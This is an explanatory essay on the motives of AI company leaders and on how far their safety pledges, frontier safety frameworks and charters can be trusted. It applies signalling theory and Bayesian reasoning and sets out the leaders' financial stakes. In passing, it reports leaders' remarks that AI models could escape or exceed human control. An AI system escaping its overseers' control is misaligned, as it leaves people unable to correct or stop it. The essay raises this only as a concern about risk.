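# Why AI company leaders pursue superintelligence, and what their motives mean for their safety promises

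## Who is racing to build superintelligence, and what have they promised?

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including science, engineering, strategy, persuasion and the design of further AI. Nobody has built it yet, although current models outdo specialists at some tasks. A more modest goal is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which would roughly match people across most intellectual work. Many in the industry treat AGI as the last step before superintelligence, because a system as good as a human AI researcher could help build its successor.

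The word "superintelligence" recently acquired a second, much looser meaning. On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". His science adviser had 60 days to propose a legal definition. Until there is one, the term covers whatever US law already counted as AI (Constantin, 2026, *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump’s AI order*), which probably includes spam filters. Company leaders use the strict sense when they warn of catastrophe.

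Frontier AI companies build the most capable general AI models, which can write, program, reason and operate a computer. The main Western ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The race also includes Chinese developers and Safe Superintelligence, a small company that OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024. But the five big Western companies have left a long public record of reasons and promises, and seven people matter most to that record.

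### The leaders and the reasons they give

Two men's motives matter at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Sam Altman is its chief executive, and Greg Brockman, a co-founder, is its president. Brockman came to run most of the company during 2026. He took over the ChatGPT product business in July, according to PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo’s Departure* (2026). By late August, Altman was still chief executive and Brockman was the boss of day-to-day operations, according to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026), which draws on reporting by The Verge. That month Brockman called the chief revenue officer to tell her that her time at the company was ending, according to The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity*.

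Altman wrote in 2023 that the upside of AGI was so great that society should not want to stop it forever, and so had to work out how to get it right. Brockman gave his reason in 2015, when he and Sutskever announced OpenAI as a non-profit. They said it would develop AI to benefit humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He founded the company in 2021 with other former OpenAI staff. He describes it as a bet that somebody will build powerful AI whatever Anthropic does, so it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier than to leave it to people who care less.

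Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind in August 2026. He is now chair of the laboratory and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet (Google, *Featured authors*). Koray Kavukcuoglu runs daily operations and the development of the Gemini models as a senior vice president, reporting to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Hassabis gives scientific discovery as his reason for pursuing AGI. He wrote in a statement that he had worked towards AGI all his life, felt that it was close, and hoped for "an incredible new age of discovery and wonder" (9to5Google, 2026, *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role*). Kavukcuoglu seems to have said little in public about his own reasons, and the closest substitute is the laboratory's mission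 to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity.

Elon Musk is chief executive of SpaceX, which in February 2026 bought xAI, the AI company he founded in 2023 and the maker of the Grok chatbot. The business has since operated as SpaceXAI and then SpaceXSI, but xAI is still the most convenient name for it. According to The Information, Musk gave his most recent explanation for building AI at an August meeting with the staff of Cursor, a coding company that SpaceX had just acquired. He reportedly said that AI models will inevitably become too advanced for humans to control, and that SpaceX therefore had to build the technology before other companies did.

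Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, objected that this makes no sense, because if nobody will be able to control the system, it shouldn't matter who builds it first. The objection is fair to the argument as reported, but the argument would make sense with the added premise that whoever builds the system first may get to shape its goals, even if nobody can steer it afterwards. Musk said something similar when he launched xAI in 2023, arguing that an AI built to be as curious as possible would find humanity too interesting to destroy. His case for hurrying would then depend on a guess about how a curious machine would behave. According to Gizmodo's account of the report, Musk also gave the Cursor staff a plainer reason for hurry, telling them that Grok was not the leader in its market and badly needed to catch up.

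Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, wrote in an open letter in July 2025 that he wanted to give everyone a "personal superintelligence" to use for their own ends. He contrasted this with rivals who, he said, want to direct the technology centrally and automate all valuable work.

These are only the leaders' stated reasons. Nearly all of them concern the good of other people, and we would expect to hear such reasons from both a sincere leader and one who wanted only money.

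### The promises, and who can enforce them

A safety commitment is a company's public promise to do, or not do, something to limit the risks of its AI, such as letting outside experts test a model before release. A statement like "We take safety seriously" does not count, because nothing the company did would clearly break it. Most safety commitments are a form of self-regulation, in which companies set and enforce their own rules without being legally required to. The three main forms are pledges to governments, frontier safety frameworks and corporate charters.

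The companies' best-known safety promises are two sets of joint pledges. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the Biden White House that they would test their models for dangerous capabilities before release, include outside experts in the testing, and protect the models from theft. In May 2024, around a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies, now including xAI, made pledges that went much further on paper. They promised to publish thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

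The Trump administration has criticised Biden's approach to AI but still asks companies for voluntary promises. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), a law firm's briefing, traces the executive order of June 2026 back to the 2023 commitments. The order provides for the government to see new models up to 30 days before their release. In early August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others agreed to a voluntary framework for these reviews. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the framework was not made public. On September 9, a group of policy advocates wrote to Trump asking him to release it (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026), since outsiders cannot tell whether a company has broken its promises without knowing what they say.

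Three weeks later, on the day of the order about "super intelligence", six technology leaders signed a further pledge at the White House. The companies at the meeting were Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*). The signatories accepted internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The pledge is not legally binding (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), although a Free Press Journal headline calls it "morally binding" (*US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the White House's terms as three instructions, the last of which was "police yourselves".

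Nobody can sue a company simply for breaking a pledge of this kind. A government can respond by complaining in public, withholding contracts or passing a law. The US Federal Trade Commission can in principle treat a broken public promise as a deceptive business practice, but it would have to show that the promise misled consumers in a way that affected their choices, and few people choose a chatbot because its maker signed a White House accord. Congress could write some of these pledges into law. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, has sections on transparency, independent audits and whistleblower protection, but it has no legal force.

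A frontier safety framework is a company's written policy linking dangerous model capabilities to the safeguards it says it will apply. The company names a capability, such as giving a novice real help in making a biological weapon, sets a threshold for it, and tests new models against that threshold. If a model reaches the threshold, the company adds safeguards before release, typically tighter security against theft and stricter limits on use. In the stronger versions, it holds the model back until the safeguards are ready. Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year, and Meta and xAI in 2025.

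The weakness of these policies is that the same company writes the threshold, runs the test, interprets the result and can rewrite the policy. Lawmakers have begun to back them with penalties. Under SB 53, which California passed in 2025, the largest developers must publish a framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. The European Union's AI Act provides for fines on makers of the most capable general models who fail to assess and reduce serious risks. But the California law holds a company to the framework it wrote itself. The company may amend that framework if it publishes the change and its reasons, and the attorney general has no power to stop it from weakening its promises. The California fine is also tiny for companies of this size. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars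 when Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, discussed their incentives in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*.

A corporate charter sets out what a company is for and who controls it. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance profit against a stated public purpose. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in Anthropic, can elect some of its directors. OpenAI's business has also been a public benefit corporation since October 2025, and a non-profit foundation controls it. Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX are ordinary companies. The 2018 "OpenAI Charter" is a statement of principles, not a corporate charter, and has no legal force of its own. In it, OpenAI promised that if another safety-minded project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing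 with that project and start helping it.

A legal charter is the hardest of the three forms for a chief executive to escape, but very few people can enforce it. Both public benefit corporations come under Delaware law, which lets shareholders with a large enough stake sue directors who neglect the public purpose. Customers, employees and the general public have no such right. The attorneys general of Delaware and California have some extra power over OpenAI because a charity controls it. Otherwise, enforcement is left mostly to investors, who may well lose money if the company keeps its promise.

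### The puzzle, and why motive matters

In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Two months earlier Musk had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, about a fortnight after he incorporated xAI. All four kept building. In September 2026 Amodei, Altman and Musk called publicly for a slowdown, and Altman acknowledged in an interview that AI could escape human control. Umoh, in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, drew the natural conclusion, that at some point a warning has to lead to a decision about what the company will do differently. (Zuckerberg has talked more about benefits than about catastrophe, so the puzzle is weaker in his case.)

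A leader who warns about superintelligence while building it may think that the technology is coming anyway and is safest in his own hands, which is roughly Amodei's position. He may sincerely want to slow down but fear that a rival would take the lead. Martin believes the companies see themselves as caught in this kind of trap, and he also describes a "collective fatalism" in the industry, a belief that any technology that can be invented eventually will be. The warnings may also be insincere but useful, since a product that might end the world sounds worth investing in. Or the leader may believe his warnings but care more about money, power or a place in history. A public warning is consistent with all of these motives, and the same leader may have more than one.

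The motives of AI company leaders matter because most of the outside checks that airlines face are missing or very new for frontier AI. Inspectors check aircraft, regulators can ground them, and courts award damages, so passengers do not usually ask whether the head of an airline sincerely cares about crashes. Where there is little law, a promise is only as reliable as the incentives and character of whoever made it. If a safety test gives an ambiguous result a week before a competitor's launch, for example, no framework can settle in advance how the company should read it. Someone senior has to decide, and what that person wants will affect the decision.

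Incentives put pressure on that person whatever his character. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in August 2026 after 27 years to co-found a public benefit corporation. According to Nolan's report on the Google reshuffle, he told the New York Times that working outside a public company leaves room for decisions that are not purely in the company's financial interest. Character is also a weak guarantee because people change jobs. Anyone who was reassured by Hassabis when Google made its promises in Seoul now has to consider whether to trust Kavukcuoglu, and Pichai above him.

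Still, why leaders build superintelligence is a separate question from whether they keep their promises. A leader who fears catastrophe may break a promise because he thinks keeping it would hand the lead to somebody worse. Another who cares only about money may keep every promise if customers, staff or regulators would punish him for breaking them. Good motives therefore don't guarantee that a leader will keep a promise, nor does breaking one prove bad faith. Leaders' motives have to be judged from what they own, what they say and what they wrote in private, and their promises from what their companies did once keeping them meant giving something up.

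## What would count as evidence of a leader's motives?

A leader's behavior is evidence of a motive only if a leader with that motive is more likely to behave that way than a leader without it. Most of what AI company leaders do doesn't meet this standard. They all raise enormous sums, compete for the same researchers and release models quickly. A leader would have to do these things to stay at the frontier whether he wanted to get rich or to cure cancer.

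### Six motives and what they predict

Leaders and their critics have proposed about six motives for building superintelligence. Money and a sincere wish to do good are the obvious ones. Control means wanting to decide how everyone else will use the technology. Fame and curiosity share a row in the table below because both make a leader want to build it first. Personal survival is the hope that superintelligence will cure ageing or disease in time for the leader to benefit. It is also a reason for caution, since a catastrophe would kill the leader too. Distrust of rivals is the motive Musk reportedly gave the staff of Cursor.

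| Motive | Conduct it predicts | Who else would do the same |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Seeks a large stake, resists caps on profit, and pays for safety only when customers, investors or regulators would punish him for refusing | A leader who wants to do good also needs billions for computing power, and may plan to give his own share away |
| Control | Keeps voting power and the right to choose directors, even when this costs him money | A leader who distrusts his rivals, or his own investors, also guards his position |
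| Fame or curiosity | Cares about scientific firsts and credit, and accepts modest pay for them | A leader who wants to do good may also put science before products |
| Personal survival | Puts medicine and longevity first, and hurries more as he gets older | A leader who wants to save other people's lives also hurries medical research |
| Distrust of rivals | Races while a rival is close, and slows down once rivals have verifiably slowed | A leader who wants money also calls on his rivals to slow down |
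| Wish to do good | Gives up revenue or power for safety, even when few people will find out, and supports rules that bind his own company | A leader who wants money does this too if safety attracts customers or the rules hurt smaller rivals more |

Outsiders can tell two motives apart only when the motives would lead a leader to different choices. A leader who gives up shares to keep his votes, for example, probably cares more about control than money. If every rival verifiably stopped, a leader who raced only out of distrust would stop too, while one who wanted money would have a reason to continue. Nobody has been able to test this, and distrust of rivals is the excuse that outsiders find hardest to check.

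The overlaps in the right-hand column cause disputes. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to its Mythos model because, it said, the model was too good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Axios reported that Altman called this "fear-based marketing". He said such marketing would suit people who wanted to keep control of AI for themselves because they thought only they could be trusted, and he compared it to announcing a bomb and then selling the bomb shelter (quoted in Hashim, *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*). The restricted release fits Anthropic's explanation and Altman's about equally well. Altman's remark could also be either his honest opinion or an attempt to damage a competitor.

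### What leaders say and what they choose

Stafford, in *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, imagines a man who insists that he loves classical music, though his Spotify account shows 847 hours of Taylor Swift in the past year. His claim is his stated preference, and his listening record is his revealed preference. Similarly, a company's stated commitment to safety is what it says it will do, and its revealed commitment is what its choices show it will do when safety requires giving something up.

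What leaders do is usually better evidence of their motives than what they say, but it still needs interpreting. The economist Paul Samuelson began the study of revealed preference in 1938, hoping to remove unobservable mental states from economics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists have largely not followed him in defining preferences purely as choices. One reason is that inferring a preference from a choice requires knowing what the person believed. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, repeats the example of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi in the belief that it is avocado. Someone who ignored her mistaken belief might conclude that she likes wasabi by the spoonful, and would then predict her later choices badly.

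This objection matters a great deal for AI because the leaders' beliefs are part of what we are trying to find out. Suppose a leader thinks that somebody will build superintelligence soon whatever he does. His decision to build it shows that he would rather do it himself than leave it to a rival. We can't infer that he prefers a world with superintelligence to one without it, because he doesn't think he can choose the second. To learn which he prefers, we would have to see what he did when someone offered him an enforceable halt.

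A choice also reveals little if the person had no real alternative. OpenAI at first gave its GPT-5.6 models only a limited release, after the US government reportedly asked for the limit, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The limited release is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI would have been cautious on its own.

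### Cheap talk

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker can make without effort or penalty, whether or not it is true. It can still be informative. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) models a sender who knows something and a receiver who acts on the sender's message. It shows that the sender in effect reports only which range the truth lies in. Suppose a builder knows that a job will take 23 days and wants the customer to expect slightly fewer. If he names an exact number, the customer will assume he has shaved a few days off, but "weeks, not months" can be both honest and believable.

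For example, suppose a model's danger is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, and only the company knows the true figure. A regulator sets the strictness of its rules equal to the danger it expects, but the company would like the rules to be 0.1 laxer than the danger warrants. The most the company can credibly report is whether the danger is above or below 0.7. The regulator sets a strictness of 0.35 if the report is "below" and 0.85 if it is "above". A company whose model is at exactly 0.7 wants a strictness of 0.6, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by lying. Companies on either side of 0.7 do better by telling the truth. If the company wanted the rules to be laxer by 0.25 or more, the regulator could learn nothing from its reports.

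In the extreme case, a sender wants the receiver to do the same thing whatever the truth is. *Cheap Talk* (2024), a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, explains that nothing the sender says is then informative. Theorists call this "babbling". A chief executive who asks the public to trust his company is close to this position, because he wants their trust whether or not he deserves it. Warnings are a little more informative, since most companies do not want people to fear their products, but not if fear brings in investors.

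### Costly signals and binding oneself

A costly signal is an act that is informative because an insincere party would find it too expensive to imitate. The classic example is a degree. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Spence imagined employers who cannot tell productive applicants from unproductive ones. A productive worker is worth 2 to the employer, and an unproductive worker is worth 1. Education does not raise productivity in this example, but each unit costs an unproductive worker 1 in money and effort, and a productive worker half as much.

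Now suppose that employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A productive worker who studies ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, more than the 1 they would get without studying. An unproductive worker who studies ends up with only 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. Only the productive workers study, so employers are right to treat a degree as a sign of productivity. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units would have this effect. If employers asked for less than 1 unit, everyone would study and a degree would no longer show who is productive.

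An expensive signal is evidence of sincerity only if it is more expensive for people who are faking. If a company spends $100 million on advertising its commitment to safety, an insincere company could spend the same and get the same publicity. Holding back a finished model is better evidence, because only a leader who fears that the model will do harm would see avoiding that harm as a return on the lost revenue.

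People can also become credible by changing their own incentives. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, described a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants the seller to believe that he won't go above $16,000. Just saying so is useless, but the buyer can make an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. The bet makes his claim true, and he can show it to the seller as proof. Schelling also noted that the seller could offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. Anyone who relies on a binding promise therefore has to ask who can release the person who made it. A company can usually release itself from its own frontier safety framework.

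### How "Decoding Intentions" applied this to AI companies

In October 2023, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied these ideas to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Toner was then on OpenAI's board, and the paper reportedly caused tension between her and Altman. *Decoding Intentions* deals mostly with governments, but one of its three case studies is about companies that release large language models.

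The paper uses four types of costly signal from Quek (2020), *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*. Quek distinguishes them by whether the sender bears the cost now or later, and whether that cost depends on the sender keeping his word.

| Type | When the sender pays | Does the cost depend on keeping his word? | Example for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, he pays only if he breaks it | A public commitment to test models |
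| Sunk costs | Now | No | A large investment in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Continuing verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, he recovers some of the cost by keeping it | Investment in models that people can interpret more easily |

Reducible costs are the least familiar of these. Quek gives the example of someone who threatens to move out after a quarrel and has already packed. Packing makes the threat more believable because part of the work of leaving is done.

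CSET defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will be penalized if he backs down. Strictly, this covers only tied hands and reducible costs, because the sender bears sunk and installment costs either way. An AI company that builds an expensive testing laboratory shows that it cared about testing, or about appearing to, when it paid for the laboratory. But that money is already spent, so it gives the company no reason to act on a bad test result later.

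The case study on language models compared OpenAI with Anthropic. OpenAI had published a "system card" with its GPT-4 model, describing the model's risks and what the company had done about them. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner thought the card had not worked well as a signal of commitment to safety, partly because the launch of ChatGPT a few months earlier had overshadowed it. Anthropic had held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released a similarly capable product. The three researchers classed the lost revenue as an installment cost and concluded that the delay made Anthropic's commitments more credible.

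The delay is better evidence than the document. But according to the paper, Anthropic's motive was to promote industry norms, not to win back the revenue through a larger market share. The delay can't establish that, because a reputation for caution might also attract business customers, researchers and investors. Dewey Murdick, then CSET's director, was more careful when he discussed the paper with Axios (2023), saying "the jury is still out" on how well this kind of signalling was working.

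In 2017 Quek tested which signals people find convincing by asking 1,707 American adults about an imaginary country that threatens war over territory. He varied how much the threat cost the country, on a scale from 0 to 10, and respondents rated the chance that it would carry out the threat, from 0 to 6. With sunk costs, the average rating was 3.42 for a cost of 0, 2.99 for a cost of 2 and 4.27 for a cost of 10. The small cost was no more convincing than no cost (the drop was not statistically significant). Tied hands and installment costs followed the same pattern, with a weaker effect for installment costs. Only reducible costs made the threat more convincing even when they were small, with average ratings of 3.11, 4.04 and 4.95 for costs of 0, 2 and 10.

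This online survey about imaginary countries measured how credible signals look, not how honest the senders are. Still, it suggests companies should not expect much credit for small sacrifices. More worryingly, in the sunk-cost experiment, 54% of the people who read about a threat backed by no sacrifice found it credible, so words alone may persuade the public more than they should.

### How far should one act change our minds?

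Bayes' rule shows how much to learn from a signal. Call a company sincere if it would accept a serious loss to limit the risks of its AI, and suppose we start out 50% confident that a particular company is sincere. It then signs a safety pledge. If 80% of sincere companies would sign, and 60% of insincere ones, our confidence should become

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.40 / 0.70 ≈ 57%.

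Now suppose that the company instead gives up a large lead over its rivals to finish its safety tests, and that 40% of sincere companies would do this but only 5% of insincere ones. Our confidence should become

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.20 / 0.225 ≈ 89%.

The second act is much better evidence, even though most sincere companies would not do it, because the strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two percentages. That ratio is 8 for the sacrifice and only 1.33 for the pledge. A company would have to sign eight independent pledges of this kind to provide as much evidence as one sacrifice. In practice the pledges aren't independent, because a company that signs one will usually sign the next for the same reasons.

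Refusals are also evidence, and when a pledge is easy to sign, they are more informative than signatures. If the company declined to sign the pledge, our confidence should fall from 50% to 33%, a bigger change than its signature would have produced.

Starting confidence also matters. Someone who was 10% confident before the sacrifice should be 47% confident after it, while someone who began at 90% should be almost certain. Two reasonable people can therefore see the same act and still disagree about the company.

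These percentages are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones. Arguments about a leader's motives are often about how frequently an insincere leader would do the same thing. When Altman describes a restricted release as marketing, he is in effect claiming that insincere companies would often do it too. If 30% of insincere companies would make the sacrifice, instead of 5%, seeing a company make it would raise our confidence in its sincerity only to 57%, the same level as the pledge does.

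The figures can also change as an industry develops. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) applies signalling theory to AI and emphasizes that a signal gets its meaning from how a community uses it. Publishing a frontier safety framework probably set Anthropic apart while it was the only company with one. Now that its main Western rivals have them too, we have to look at what the frameworks contain.

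### Five tests of a promise

The theory suggests five questions to ask about any safety commitment.

1. Does keeping it cost something? This is Spence's condition. The 2023 promise to protect models from theft, for instance, is weak evidence of concern for the public, because a company would want to protect such valuable property anyway.

2. Can outsiders check it? Schelling pointed out that when nobody can observe performance, the parties may have to write the bargain in terms of something they can observe, as when an employer pays a salesman for his sales and not his effort. "We will invest heavily in safety" fails this test, and "we will publish our test results before release" passes it. Checkable claims also make silence informative. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which people can withhold information but cannot lie about it. In that situation,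 a company that keeps a result to itself invites the suspicion that the result was bad.

3. Is it hard to reverse? Schelling argued that visible loopholes weaken a threat, and so does any room for discretion in carrying it out. The same is true of promises. If a company promises to stop at "unacceptable" risk and decides for itself what is acceptable, it has kept most of its freedom.

4. Can someone else enforce it? Schelling observed that "the right to be sued is the power to make a promise", since nobody would lend money to a borrower whom no court could touch. An enforcer can also sit inside the company. Altman often pointed out that OpenAI's board could fire him, and Murdick counted this as a costly signal.

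5. Did the company make it before the cost fell due? A company that waits until it has decided what to do can write a promise to fit. Frontier safety frameworks pass this test, at least on paper, because they rest on what the Carnegie Endowment (2024) calls "if-then commitments". People can agree on these without agreeing on how soon the danger will arrive.

One weakness of the fifth test is that distant promises are easy to make. Schelling's remedy was to divide a large bargain into a series of small ones, so that each party can test the other's good faith without risking much. A promise that a company must keep with every new model is therefore a more useful test than one it must keep only once, just before AGI, when it may be too late to learn that the company didn't mean it.

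The most worrying promises pass the first test and fail the second and fourth. They require a large sacrifice, and nobody can see or punish a breach, so whether they are kept depends on the leader's character. A promise that a court would enforce may be very reliable whatever the leader wants, but keeping it shows only that he obeys court orders. His decision to accept the court's power is better evidence of his motives, particularly if he could have lobbied for something weaker.

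### What these methods can miss

The Bayesian example divides companies into sincere and insincere, but real leaders have mixed motives. A leader may want superintelligence to benefit everyone and also want to be the person who delivers it. He might happily give up a billion dollars for safety but refuse to give up his job. His sacrifice would be good evidence that money is not his main motive, but almost no evidence about whether he wants control. Before treating a sacrifice as proof of good intentions, we should check that the leader gave up something he wanted.

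Self-deception is harder to detect. *Priors and Desires* presents a mathematical model in which people's beliefs depend on what they stand to gain or lose, as well as on their information. In the model, someone who has chosen a picnic judges the chance of rain differently from someone staying at home, because he has a stake in the weather. A founder whose fortune depends on reaching superintelligence first could similarly come to believe that the world is safest if he does. Because he would be sincere, he might make large sacrifices for his mission and write the same things in his diary as in his press releases, so neither his sacrifices nor his diary would expose the error. The best check is probably whether his estimates of the risk tend to change in whichever direction suits the company.

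Many safety measures also make money. Business customers want models that follow instructions and don't leak data, and a serious accident could ruin the company responsible. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that companies may see costs differently from governments, so what an official sees as a sacrifice may be an ordinary business expense. Profitable safety measures are therefore poor evidence of a good motive, even if they are dependable.

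A leader might break a promise he sincerely made because circumstances have changed. His company may have learned that a danger was smaller than it feared, or that a less careful rival has caught up. But an insincere leader would offer the same explanation. The explanation is more believable if the company named the exception in advance, or if it replaces the old promise with one that is about as hard to keep. If the company first mentions the exception a week before a profitable launch and offers nothing in place of the old promise, we should put less weight on its next promise, even if the explanation is true.

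## What do the leaders personally stand to gain or lose?

The seven leaders give similar reasons for building superintelligence, but they have very different amounts of money at stake. Altman owns almost none of OpenAI, Brockman's share is worth tens of billions of dollars, and no reliable figure for Hassabis's holdings is public.

### What each leader owns

Brockman disclosed on May 4, 2026, while testifying in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that his stake in the company was worth almost $30 billion. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026), Musk's lawyer asked why he had not donated most of it to OpenAI's non-profit foundation, and pressed him about a 2017 journal entry on what would take him to $1 billion. OpenAI usually answers such complaints by saying that the foundation owns about a quarter of the business. The Business Index's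 *Greg Brockman Is Now Worth Eight Times More Than Sam Altman* (2026) gives a lower figure of $25.5 billion for September, from the Forbes 400 list. Both numbers are estimates because OpenAI's shares do not trade publicly.

Altman told Vanity Fair on September 11, 2026 that he had no direct equity in OpenAI, only a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old investment by Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run. He now calls having no equity a mistake because he thinks it made people trust him less (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*).

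Altman has other ways to profit from AI. Musk's lawyers showed the court a list of nine companies that Altman had invested in and that had done business with OpenAI. According to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026), his holdings in them were worth more than $2 billion on December 31, 2025, including $1.7 billion in Helion, which hopes to sell OpenAI electricity from nuclear fusion. Musk and several state attorneys general accuse Altman of self-dealing. Altman rejected Musk's claims in court and testified that he recused himself on both sides of OpenAI's 2024 agreement with Helion. Even with those recusals, he would still gain financially if AI companies need more power.

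Anthropic's seven founders own nearly equal stakes, which the company disclosed on October 26, 2026 in its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public. Dario Amodei had 240.6 million shares on September 30, worth $14.2 billion at the last private price, according to *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19. By the next afternoon they traded at about $85, which made each founder's stake worth about $20 billion, according to *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Each founder had also sold about $280 million of shares in the offering.

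Musk has the largest fortune, but much of it has little to do with chatbots. When SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, Forbes estimated that he owned about 43% of the combined company, a stake worth roughly $540 billion. The deal valued xAI at a fifth of the total, and the rest was mostly rockets and satellites. SpaceX has since gone public, so the current figure will be different. In November 2025, Tesla's shareholders also approved an award that could give Musk around $1 trillion in shares if the company meets targets that include delivering a million robots. Zuckerberg owned about 13% of Meta in the spring of 2025, a stake then worth roughly $200 billion, and had about 61% of the votes.

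Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google in 2014, for a reported £400 million shared among its owners, and has been an employee since. Alphabet does not appear to have published how many shares he or Kavukcuoglu owns. Both presumably receive Alphabet shares, whose value depends much more on advertising than on who builds superintelligence first. Alphabet also profits when Anthropic, one of its main rivals, does well. Google and Amazon together own stakes in Anthropic worth about $316 billion, and Anthropic has promised to spend about $121 billion on Google's cloud.

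If governments halted frontier AI, Zuckerberg would still own a very profitable advertising business and Musk would still have his rocket company. Brockman and the Anthropic founders would lose most of their wealth, at least on paper. Amodei, one of those founders, is thus among the leaders with the most to lose from a halt, and he is also among those who warn most about the technology. Because his warnings go against his financial interest, there is some reason to believe them, but that interest is also a reason to worry about what he would do if they came true.

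### How delay costs money

Share prices depend on what buyers expect a company to earn, so shareholders lose money immediately if a delay lets a rival get ahead. Each Anthropic founder loses about $240 million for every dollar the share price falls. On November 20, amid a wider drop in technology stocks, it fell from about $97 to $85, and each founder lost nearly $3 billion. Thousands of employees own shares too, so a leader who holds back a model may be cutting his colleagues' pay, and they can leave for a competitor.

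A public offering adds pressure to have good news at a particular time. Altman has resisted some of this. He told Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, that OpenAI's offering would be "ill-timed" given the safety concerns and would not happen before 2027. He also said he would readily defy his investors if he needed to pause or stop. His statement about investors is only talk until he does it, and it is easier for Altman than for Brockman, who owns the shares. Postponing the offering is a real decision, but OpenAI can still raise money privately, so it may not be giving up much.

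Compute contracts, which are agreements to rent or buy chips and data centers, often years ahead, are harder to escape. In an amended S-1 on November 2, Anthropic put its purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). (The $417 billion in Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, comes from the October filing and counts only leases.) Third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, so Anthropic has promised to spend about 13 years of revenue at that rate. The payments run over about two decades, according to Rijo. If they were equal, which they surely aren't, Anthropic would owe about $45 billion a year whether or not it released anything.

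Anthropic's third-quarter results suggest why a company that may need to stop would still sign contracts like these. It went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million. It attributed the change mainly to $5.0 billion spent on compute under short-term contracts, which costs far more than compute reserved years ahead, and $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for matching donations. A company can therefore save a great deal by reserving compute early, but it then needs rapid growth to pay for it.

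Falling behind competitors can also slow a company's revenue growth. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, but by only 47% from the second to the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, connects the slowdown with a period when Anthropic's models had slipped relative to OpenAI's, though he also mentions claims that demand is seasonal. Revenue still rose by more than $5 billion from the second quarter to the third.

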